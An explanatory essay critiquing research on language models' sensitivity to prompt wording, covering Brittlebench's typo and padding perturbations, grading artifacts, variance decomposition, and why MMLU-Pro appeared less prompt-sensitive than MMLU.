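A misspelt question requires the same knowledge as a correctly spelt one, so differences in difficulty should be less of a problem when testers change only how a question is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on eight benchmarks before and after adding typos, stray spaces or quotation marks, or rewording the questions. By its main measure, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points on average, GPT-5 lost 5.1 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5.

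Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Eight models were tested on these: the two commercial ones, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. The other two are GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution, and HumanEval, where it has to write a program.

### Fifteen changes to a prompt

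The researchers used 15 changes in four families.

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"); spaces around punctuation; runs of spaces inside the text; merged words; split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona for the model to adopt; an emotional appeal; an explanatory paraphrase |
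| Paraphrase | New vocabulary; new sentence structure; free rewording |

Some of these changes are harsher than they sound. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting typos, and so does each character within a chosen word. The problem about Natalia's clips might begin "Natalai slod cilps to 48 freidns in Arpil". The rule for runs of spaces inserts one to ten spaces after about every tenth character, often in the middle of a word. A person can skip over a gap inside a word, but the gap changes the tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads.

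Romanou and colleagues consider a question's meaning preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. For this reason, they kept typos out of equations. Three experts then checked 35 questions per benchmark for each of the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words), and GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions by the same rules. The paper reports that 99.8% of the altered questions kept their meaning.

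That figure may be too high for the riskiest changes, because the experts agreed only 89% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one must have thought the change had damaged the question. Deleting a "not", for example, could reverse the answer. Even a few per cent of damaged questions would matter, since typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 4.3 points.

### What the models lost

The table gives results for six of the eight models, tested without worked examples in the prompt. The second column is the average score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the next four show the drop in points caused by the most harmful change in each family.

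| Model | Unchanged score | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average of the four | Average of all 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
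| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

The 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore an average of four worst cases: runs of spaces, quotation marks, the explanatory paraphrase and new sentence structure. This is a sensible measure for a company that can't control how its customers type. But the worst result in each family of changes partly reflects bad luck, and using it exaggerates the usual differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost more than twice as much as GPT-5 on the worst-case measure, but only slightly more when all 15 changes count equally. Typos alone lowered each model's score by 9.3 points.

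The averages are also uncertain because the benchmarks differ so much. The 95% interval for the worst word-level loss is 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the data can't show which model is more sensitive to damaged words.

Ten of the 15 changes lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, including some that barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, such as spaces around punctuation. Padding had almost no effect on GPT-5. An even loss of about 4 points seems more likely to come from something those runs had in common, perhaps a setting, than from sensitivity to ten different changes. Subtracting those 4 points leaves GPT-5 with losses of 5.3 points from typos and 4.3 from deleted stopwords, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 4.3 and 4.6. Repeating the unchanged questions alongside each set of altered ones would test this explanation.

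Larger models did somewhat better, though not consistently. Llama 3.1 70B lost half as much as Llama 3.1 8B on the worst-case measure, but Qwen3-8B lost more than the smaller Qwen3-4B. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from size in 50 open models. The researchers measured how combinations of words affect a model's confidence in the right answer, as when "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, rather than comparing answers. When they changed the prompt template, these effects shifted less in larger models and in prompts with worked examples. But in the cases they examined closely, most of the important effects changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

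None of the eight models tested in *Brittlebench* came close to a perfect score. The best average was 81.5%, and GPT-5 scored only 74.0% because it had to answer with a single letter after minimal reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about the brittleness of a model that scores 96%.

The changes also affected which model looked best. A single change altered the order of the six open models on a benchmark in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and new lines changed the rankings most, while spaces around punctuation had little effect. In a separate test, Romanou and colleagues combined two changes at a time on MMLU, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 45%.

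### Answers that the grader could not read

Some of the largest drops in score probably have little to do with what the models know. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.1% on the unchanged questions and 10.7% with quotation marks around the prompt. Random guessing would have scored over 20%. The model scored lower than that probably because many of its replies were in a form the grader didn't accept.

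The programming results have a related problem. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%, because models copied the altered text into their programs. If a prompt splits "number" into "numbe r", a program that uses the split name won't run. Testers usually run the answer together with the prompt, which contains the start of the program, so even a correct continuation could fail.

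On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, which Romanou and colleagues interpret as unstable reasoning. But the baseline scores are suspiciously low. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 53.8% of the unchanged questions, while the much smaller Gemma2-9b-it solved 87% of the GSM8K originals in Apple's study. Added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 11.8 points, so difficulty with the mathematics probably doesn't explain its low score on the unchanged prompt.

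How researchers run a test can affect a model's score more than any typo. Qwen3-32B averaged 54.8% on the unchanged multiple-choice questions in the March 2026 version of *Brittlebench* and 81.5% on the same six benchmarks in the October version. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 stayed the same. Presumably the researchers changed how the open models gave their answers or how the software read them.

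Layout alone can have effects of this size. When a prompt includes solved examples, testers have to separate them with something. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as separators, including a comma, a hash sign and a new line. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by changing the separator. Llama 3.1 70B was about as sensitive as the 8B version, and its gap on a test of common sense was larger, at 40 points compared with 29.

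GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an @ sign. The low score is an outlier, since GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points that would fall below 6 without the question mark. The gap between the best and worst scores depends on only two of the 30 results, and it tends to widen as testers try more characters.

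Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points, so it could evidently answer many of the questions it had been marked wrong on. The lower score still reflects brittleness if the confusing layout led the model to choose the wrong option, but it reflects a grading error if the model gave the right answer in an unexpected form.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that grading methods cause much of the sensitivity that researchers have attributed to models. One common method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, rather than by reading its reply. If the model was about to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", it gives every option a tiny probability as the next word, and the order of those probabilities may depend on the prompt and have little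 to do with the answer the model would have reached. A program that searches written replies for an exact phrase can also miss right answers that are worded differently.

To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. They compared the usual scoring with the verdicts of a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 results with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so 1.7 is probably meant.)

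Rankings also became steadier. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Stable results don't require a language model, since on MATH a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2, gave results about as stable as the judge's.

The model judging the answers also adds some variation to the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Hua and colleagues therefore had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's.

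Under human marking, total scores had a low standard deviation across templates, but results on individual questions often changed. GPT-4.1-mini's result changed at least once on 32% of the MATH questions, and Gemma-2-9B's did on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The stable totals therefore don't establish Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

The study also left the questions unchanged. Rigid scoring can explain much of the effect of separators, and probably of padding in small models. It explains Claude Opus 4.5's drop in score from typos less convincingly, because the grader only had to recognise a letter, and padding hardly affected that.

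### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts, one from the items and one from the prompts. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *q* is the share of prompts with which a model gets a particular item right, and *a* is its accuracy over all items and prompts, then

total variance = a(1 − a)

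item part = variance of q across the items

prompt part = average of q(1 − q) over the items

The two parts add up to the total. An item the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the prompt part, because *q*(1 − *q*) is zero. An item it gets right with half the prompts adds the most, 0.25. The prompt share, which the paper uses as its brittleness score, is the prompt part divided by the total.

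The prompt share depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose three models each take a 100-item test, and exactly four items flip half the time for each model. The prompt part of the variance is then 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for all three.

| Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Accuracy | Total variance | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 4 | 28 | 70% | 0.2100 | 5% |
| 93 | 4 | 3 | 95% | 0.0475 | 21% |
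| 96 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 0.0196 | 51% |

The same number of answers change in each row, but the brittleness score is ten times as high in the last row as in the first. Few errors leave little total variance, so a handful of unstable items can make up most of it. With many prompts of about equal difficulty, the prompt share is roughly 1 minus Cohen's kappa, and it becomes just as unreliable near the ceiling.

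Romanou and colleagues point out that a more aggressive set of changes would raise every score, so the scores are useful only for comparing models that faced the same changes. Each model also answered each version only once, so the part attributed to the prompt includes any ordinary variation between runs.

### Why MMLU and GPQA stand out

Prompts accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while items accounted for most of it on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute the difference to saturation. They think many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in how robust they are to wording.

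The last row of the table shows that the arithmetic allows for this. But the calculation can't show what distinguishes one model from another, because it splits the variance within each model and then adds up the results.

The explanation also doesn't fit the accuracies. GPQA is far from saturated for models like these. The paper's tables give only averages over all six benchmarks, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' open models averaged 45% on GPQA and 76% on MMLU. ARC is much easier. Hua and colleagues, using a language model as judge, found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on ARC-Challenge and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96%. If saturation raised the share of variance from prompts, ARC should have had one of the highest shares, but most of its variance came from the items.

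Guessing explains GPQA better. Suppose a model knows some of the answers for certain and guesses the rest at random, with a fresh guess for every prompt. If there are *n* options and its overall accuracy is *a*, the formulas above reduce to

prompt share = 1 / (n × a)

With four options and an accuracy of 45%, the prompt share is 56%, and *Brittlebench* also reports a share of over half. The benchmark doesn't need to be saturated for this to happen, and the prompt changes only need to make the model guess again. Ten options would reduce the share to 22%, which may help explain why MMLU-Pro reports lower prompt sensitivity.

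Guessing alone doesn't explain these results, however. If Gemma-2-9B made a new guess among four options each time, its results with all 12 templates would be the same on only about 3% of the questions it guessed. When humans marked the answers, the results were the same on 52% of GPQA Diamond questions and 86% of ARC questions. The model therefore either knew the answer or kept returning to the same wrong one on about half of GPQA Diamond. Converting the agreement figures into prompt shares gives about 30% for GPQA Diamond and 22% for ARC. By this measure, GPQA Diamond is more sensitive than ARC, as expected if the model were guessing, but its share is well below half.

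Consistent mistakes could explain why prompts accounted for a low share of the variance on some other hard benchmarks. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA will give the same wrong answer however the question is spelt. A faulty answer key has the same effect because the model is marked wrong with every prompt. In both cases, the variance is attributed to the difficulty of the item.

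The MMLU result is harder to explain. At 76% accuracy, guessing would produce a prompt share of only 33%. Unreadable answers may account for some of the rest, because a model that fails to give a usable answer with one kind of padding would seem to flip on questions it otherwise always gets right. Romanou and colleagues could test both explanations with their existing results by leaving out padding and calculating the prompt share for each model on each benchmark. The share should be highest for the models closest to 100% if saturation is the cause, and for the weakest models if guessing is. The results for whole models lean towards guessing, since prompts accounted for somewhat over a quarter of the variance in the two commercial models and about half in most of the open ones.

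### Whether reasoning helps

A model that writes a chain of thought has a chance to work out what a garbled question means before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, using typos, deleted stopwords and runs of spaces.

| | Letter only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged questions | 92.00% | 93.02% |
| Altered questions | 89.21% | 90.64% |
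| Points lost | 2.79 | 2.38 |
| Increase in errors | 35% | 34% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from damaged text by 0.41 points. The difference is statistically significant because the comparison covers 83,870 answers with each method, but it nearly disappears after adjusting for the smaller headroom at 93% accuracy. The model made fewer mistakes when it reasoned, but damaged text increased them by about the same proportion with or without reasoning.

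These scores are the closest that *Brittlebench* comes to a saturated benchmark. They are higher than the 78.6% in the earlier table, presumably because they pool all the questions instead of giving six benchmarks equal weight. *Brittlebench* also leaves out any question where a program couldn't find the answer in the model's reply. If damaged prompts led to more of these replies, leaving them out would hide part of the loss.

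Romanou and colleagues think that reasoning fails to prevent errors when altering the question also makes the reasoning worse. GPT-5 rated the quality of the written reasoning from 0 to 100, and the average was about 2 points lower on altered questions. Reasoning that accompanied correct answers also got higher ratings. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer while rating, so it may have marked down reasoning that headed towards a wrong one. If so, the lower ratings on altered questions may partly reflect lower accuracy.

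Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning because the prompt asked it to. Newer models have a separate reasoning mode, in which they may work on a problem at length before replying. Two studies from late 2026 compared models with this mode on and off, and neither found that it reliably helps.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a task went from images of the attempt, and measured how much rewording the instructions changed the scores. Reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash, a large Qwen3 model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to the wording, but made GPT-5.1 less sensitive. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. However, scoring an attempt is different from answering a question with one correct answer, and wording can more easily change the result when the attempt is borderline.

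*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) is closer to *Brittlebench*. It compared typos, including slips to a neighbouring key and swapped letters, with filler text that lengthened the prompt but left the original words intact. Filler did little harm, while typos consistently lowered accuracy. With its thinking mode on, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos, more than any other model or setting in the study. With the mode off, it lost about 9 points. Its accuracy on clean questions was nearly the same in both modes, so a higher starting score can't explain the larger drop.

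By contrast, brief reasoning had made GPT-5.4 less sensitive to Zhang and colleagues' nonsense text. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant text but also gives it more opportunity to build on a misread word. Some of the loss from keyboard typos may also come from faulty questions, if the typos could fall on digits. Changing 48 to 58, for example, changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly will be marked wrong. But the same faulty questions would lower GPT-5.4's score in both modes, so they wouldn't readily explain why thinking made its loss larger.

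## Why MMLU-Pro's harder questions showed less prompt sensitivity

In their 2024 paper *MMLU-Pro*, Yubo Wang and colleagues reported that their harder successor to MMLU was less sensitive to prompts than the original. They tried 24 prompts on both benchmarks. The gap between a model's best and worst total scores was usually 4 to 5 points on MMLU but only about 2 on MMLU-Pro, and the largest gap fell from 10.98 points to 3.74. This is unexpected because a change of prompt is most likely to change answers to questions at the edge of a model's ability, so a harder benchmark should be more sensitive than an easy one.

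A model's total score can stay the same across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change, and MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in more than difficulty. The lower prompt sensitivity on MMLU-Pro therefore doesn't necessarily mean that brittleness occurs mainly on easy, saturated benchmarks and fades on hard ones.

### How MMLU became MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues first removed easy questions by giving MMLU to eight small open models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and dropping every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions (42%), including 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

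MMLU-Pro combines 6,810 questions from MMLU with harder material: 4,083 problems from a science and engineering website; 598 from TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem; and 541 from SciBench, a collection of college science problems. The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote more wrong answers to bring each question from four options to ten. The example in its prompt adds options to a question about the United Nations Security Council, such as a council of 20 members, half of them with a veto. Experts checked the answer key and discarded questions that lacked information or needed a picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and experts reviewed these and deleted some, leaving an average of 9.47 options per question.

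Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU. The table shows five models' percentage scores when they answered directly and when they wrote out a chain of thought first.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
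| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

### The test with 24 prompts

Wang and colleagues describe the prompt test in two short paragraphs and a chart. They call the prompts "different but reasonable", and slides by Chen, one of the paper's core contributors, describe them similarly. The paper's text and appendix don't list the 24 prompts or the models tested. Wang and colleagues also don't explain there whether the models reasoned or answered directly in this test, or whether the method was the same for both benchmarks.

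Lack of headroom can't explain why strong models looked steadier on MMLU-Pro. It makes scores look stable when they are near the maximum, and MMLU-Pro lowered them. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. If two prompts both score 88.7%, at most 23% of its answers can switch between right and wrong. At 72.6%, the limit is 55%. Similarly, if a prompt lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 0.5 on every question, a model at 88.7% loses 6 points and a model at 72.6% loses 11. By this reasoning, GPT-4o's scores should have varied nearly twice as much across prompts on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU.

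The predicted drop in prompt sensitivity is smaller for weaker models. Llama-3-8B scored 62.7% on MMLU and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro, which are about equally far from 50%. The same prompt effect would lower its score by 12.2 points on MMLU and 10.5 on MMLU-Pro. A small model's sensitivity should therefore have fallen slightly, but by far less than half.

### Two ways to judge a spread of 2 points

Consider a model that scores 65% on MMLU and 35% on MMLU-Pro, roughly like Llama-3-8B or Gemma-7B. In proportion to its accuracy, the two spreads are nearly the same:

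4.5 / 65 = 7%

2 / 35 = 6%

Dividing by accuracy makes sense if a bad prompt spoils a fixed share of a model's answers, whatever the question. Suppose a prompt leads the model to answer 7% of questions in a form that the grading software can't read. The model loses 7% of its right answers, which is 4.6 points on MMLU and 2.5 on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro loss shrinks to about 1.8 points because Wang and colleagues' software picks an option at random when it can't find an answer, and one pick in ten is right. In this scenario the model is equally sensitive to the prompt on both benchmarks, and the losses roughly match the published figures.

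Log-odds are also a reasonable measure, though, and on that scale the same model's spread falls by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.09. Dividing by accuracy also makes the result unremarkable only for weak models. For a model like GPT-4o, a fall from 4.5 points to 2 would be a large improvement even in proportion to accuracy, from 5.1% to 2.8%.

A different calculation asks how much spread would appear if prompts had no overall effect, and each new prompt simply flipped some answers here and others there. Let *q* be the chance that the model gets a particular item right with a randomly chosen prompt. If the flips on different items are unrelated, the total score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of

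√( average of q(1 − q) / number of items )

and the gap between the best and worst of 24 prompts is, on average, about 3.9 times that. If two prompts give different results on 20% of the items, the average of q(1 − q) is 0.10. With 12,032 items the standard deviation is then 0.29 points, and the expected spread is 1.1 points. In the most extreme case, where every item is a coin toss and half of all results flip between any two prompts, the expected spread is still only 1.8 points.

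| Results that flip between two prompts | Expected spread over 24 prompts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points |

A spread of 2 points on MMLU-Pro is therefore compatible with thousands of answers changing. It says very little about individual items.

MMLU has slightly more items, so by the same arithmetic unrelated flips could produce a spread of only 1.0 to 1.6 points there, far short of the observed 4 or 5. Most of the spread on MMLU must have come from prompts that pushed many answers in the same direction. Subtracting the variance from unrelated flips leaves a spread of about 4.3 points on MMLU and between 0.9 and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. So the drop in the total score's sensitivity to prompts is probably real, and any explanation has to account for prompts no longer pushing many answers in the same direction.

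### Guessing and favourite letters

Wang and colleagues suspected that MMLU's four options were part of the problem, since a model can often find the right one by luck or by a shortcut. MMLU-Pro's ten options reduce the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 10%. Guessing was a good explanation for why prompts accounted for a high share of the variance on GPQA in *Brittlebench*, so it is worth considering here too.

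MMLU-Pro's ten answer options, compared with MMLU's four, explain little of its lower prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model scores 65% on MMLU and 35% on MMLU-Pro, and that it knows some answers for certain and guesses the rest at random. It must then be guessing on 47% of MMLU questions and 72% of MMLU-Pro questions. Each guess among ten options adds only about half as much variance as a guess among four, but the model guesses more often on MMLU-Pro. If it guessed afresh with every prompt, its scores would have a spread of about 1.0 points on MMLU and 0.9 on MMLU-Pro.

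Guesses could push the total score in one direction if a model favours a particular letter when it is unsure, the favourite depends on the prompt, and the answer key is uneven. Suppose C is the correct answer to 27% of MMLU questions and A to 23%. If a model guessed C with one prompt and A with another, its score would change by 1.9 points. With an equally uneven key on MMLU-Pro, where the shares would be 10.8% and 9.2%, it would change by 1.2 points. Letter preferences might therefore explain perhaps 0.7 points of the 2.5-point fall in prompt sensitivity.

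Models also still favour certain letters when they have ten options. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models on MMLU-Pro after rearranging the options so that every correct answer was A, then B, and so on through J. Llama-3.1 405B scored between 70.5% and 75.3% depending on the letter, and Qwen2-7B between 38.5% and 52.2%. In an ordinary test, the correct answers are spread across all the letters, so most of this bias cancels out.

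### The same questions with four options and with ten

MMMU-Pro, an image-based benchmark, makes it possible to change the number of answer options and nothing else. Its makers took an older benchmark, MMMU, removed the questions that models could answer without seeing the picture, and released the remaining 1,730 in versions with four options and with ten. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) ran both versions on two models, the small open InternVL2.5-8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 59 prompts each.

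One prompt told the model to act as a careless student who rushes and makes mistakes. Gemini's score with four answer options fell to 18.3%, worse than guessing. Gemini was following the prompt, so this isn't prompt sensitivity in any useful sense, and the table leaves that prompt out for Gemini. InternVL mostly ignored the prompt.

| Model and prompts | Four options | Spread | Ten options | Spread |
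|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, all prompts | 40.9–50.1% | 9.2 | 27.1–36.9% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without the careless student | 52.7–65.9% | 13.2 | 39.8–54.6% | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, also without prompts that invite reasoning | 52.7–59.5% | 6.8 | 39.8–44.5% | 4.7 |

The spread doesn't shrink in the first two rows. Ismithdeen and colleagues, who compared standard deviations instead of extremes, also concluded that increasing the number of options from four to ten made no significant difference to robustness.

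The last row looks more like the MMLU-Pro result. Gemini's spread fell by about 2 points as its accuracy fell from around 57% to around 42%, but as a share of accuracy, the spread barely changed, from 12% to 11%. This is weak evidence of a pattern because there are only two models, and with only 1,730 questions, unrelated answer changes on a fifth of the items would by themselves produce a spread of over 3 points.

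### Prompts that stop a model from reasoning

The gap between Gemini's second and third rows comes from five prompts that let the model reason before answering. GPT-4o showed the same effect. On the four-option questions, it scored 52.7% when told to respond only with the letter of the best answer and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line of its response, which leaves room for reasoning without mentioning it.

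On hard questions, whether a prompt allows reasoning can matter more than all its other features. GPT-4o gained 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned, compared with 1.5 on MMLU. If only some prompts in a set allow reasoning, MMLU-Pro will look far more sensitive to prompts than MMLU.

Wang and colleagues' 24 prompts can't have differed in whether they got the model to reason before answering, at least not for models like those in their table. The smallest gain from reasoning on MMLU-Pro was 3.9 points, for Llama-3-8B, and the largest spread across the 24 prompts was 3.74. Presumably every prompt used the paper's standard method for MMLU-Pro, which asks for a chain of thought and includes five solved examples to show the model how to lay out its answer.

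It is less clear what happened on MMLU. Wang and colleagues note that MMLU scores are sensitive to the scoring method. If they scored MMLU by comparing answer probabilities, as testers often do, and MMLU-Pro from written reasoning, the comparison mixes two kinds of test. Hua and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities can vary far more from prompt to prompt. A difference in scoring would also push many answers in the same direction, as the arithmetic requires.

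Reasoning by itself seems a weaker explanation for the lower prompt sensitivity. In *Brittlebench*, it barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses on damaged questions, and an effect that small wouldn't halve any model's spread in scores across prompts.

### Faulty questions, and questions that always fail

Correcting or removing MMLU's mistakes might have made scores less sensitive to the prompt. Reviewers found 350 wrong answers in the key and 385 unusable questions among the MMLU items that passed the first filter. In its abstract, *MMLU-Pro* claims only that the new benchmark removes "part of" MMLU's trivial and noisy questions.

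But most faulty items have little effect on the spread. A model loses the same point to a wrong answer key with every prompt. A question that refers to a missing diagram may get a different guess each time, but those guesses mostly cancel out. For faulty items to account for 2.5 points of spread on MMLU, a change of prompt would have to raise or lower the number of these 735 questions scored correct by about 350, and nothing suggests that prompts do this.

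Questions that a model fails with every prompt are a more promising explanation, because they can't add to the spread in scores. MMLU-Pro should have many such questions for small models, since Wang and colleagues selected questions that small models tended to get wrong. The table shows how this could work for an invented model.

| | Always right | Could go either way | Always wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
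| MMLU | 45% | 40% | 15% | 65% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25% | 20% | 55% | 35% |

The model has a 50% chance of answering each question in the middle column correctly. A bad prompt that cuts that chance to 39% lowers its score by 4.4 points on MMLU and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. The prompt does the same damage to each borderline question on both benchmarks, but a smaller share of MMLU-Pro's questions are borderline.

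Ismithdeen and colleagues' results with images fit this account. When they showed the models each question only as a picture, with no separate text, scores were the lowest of the three formats and varied the least.

This explanation is less convincing for strong models. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro, and the experts attributed 35% to missing knowledge, 39% to flawed reasoning and 12% to miscalculation. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will probably fail whatever the prompt, and that would account for about 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. Errors in reasoning or arithmetic might not recur on another try, and they account for about 14 per 100. On MMLU, GPT-4o got only 11 in 100 wrong in total. It therefore probably has more borderline questions on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, so its scores should have varied more across prompts.

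### What happens to individual answers

Nalbandyan and colleagues ran the most informative test of individual answers on MMLU-Pro. They gave each of their nine models ten prompts and counted how often two prompts led to the same answer, right or wrong. They introduce the test with a question about whose portrait was on the $500 bill. Llama-3.1 70B correctly chose William McKinley with one prompt but chose Benjamin Franklin with another.

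The best model, Llama-3.1 405B, gave the same answer in 79.8% of such comparisons, and the worst, Mistral Nemo 12B, did so in 46.7%. The researchers also ran a single prompt five times with some deliberate randomness, which shows that little can be learned from the total.

| Model | Average score, five runs | Spread over five runs | Same answer in two runs | Same answer with two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
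| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.7% | 0.3 points | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.4% | 0.4 points | 79.8% | 70.8% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 51.5% | 0.5 points | 63.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 44.6% | 0.5 points | 92.5% | 49.1% |

Llama-3.1 405B's total score varied by only 0.3 points over five runs, even though its answer changed at least once on about 3,200 questions, leaving 73.4% of answers the same in all five. A small spread is what one would expect if the changes on different questions were unrelated, since gains and losses would mostly cancel. Even if every disagreement between two runs had been a switch between right and wrong, the expected spread over five runs would be only 0.6 points.

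Many of the disagreements are switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect the score. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, nine of them wrong, so a model can change its answers often without its score changing. These figures are therefore only an upper limit on how often answers flip between right and wrong.

Qwen2-7B nearly always gave the same answer when the prompt stayed the same, but gave a different answer about half the time when the prompt changed. For Llama-3.1 405B, rerunning one prompt with randomness caused almost as much disagreement as changing the prompt. Two models can therefore react to a new prompt for different reasons, and we can't distinguish those reasons without repeated runs of the same prompt. In a technical report, the Wharton business school likewise found that models answered inconsistently even when the question and prompt were identical, and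 that aggregate scores often hid this inconsistency.

Total scores in this study also varied with the prompt. One prompt, which demanded a single-letter reply, lowered scores so sharply that Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it from their analysis. It probably just stopped the models from reasoning, though they call the drop a curious phenomenon. Mistral Large scored 68.5% with its best prompt and 49.9% with its worst, a gap about the size of GPT-4o's gain from reasoning. Without the single-letter prompt, they report spreads of 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, although their abstract puts the maximum at 10. Wang and colleagues used more than twice as many prompts and found a spread of at most 3.74 points. The solved examples in their prompts may explain some of the difference, since Nalbandyan and colleagues gave none.

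Results on their other benchmarks don't support the idea that harder questions make answers more consistent. All nine models were more consistent across prompts on AGIEval than on MMLU-Pro. AGIEval's questions come from exams such as the SAT and have at most five options. In repeated runs on MATH, 85% of answers to the easiest problems were identical, compared with 29.6% for the hardest.

Few studies have tested both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so it is harder to establish whether individual answers are steadier on MMLU-Pro. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) measured how often models gave the same answer to an MMLU question when the prompt's layout changed, with randomness turned off. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than half the time for every pair of layouts. The GPT-3.5 models did so less than half the time, and only 16% of the time between Markdown and JSON. These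 rates are no higher than those on MMLU-Pro, but the models and prompts were different.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did test the same models on both benchmarks. Average accuracy was 15 points lower on MMLU-Pro. They also found that accuracy and consistency were closely linked, which implies a similar drop in consistency, the opposite of what the totals suggest.

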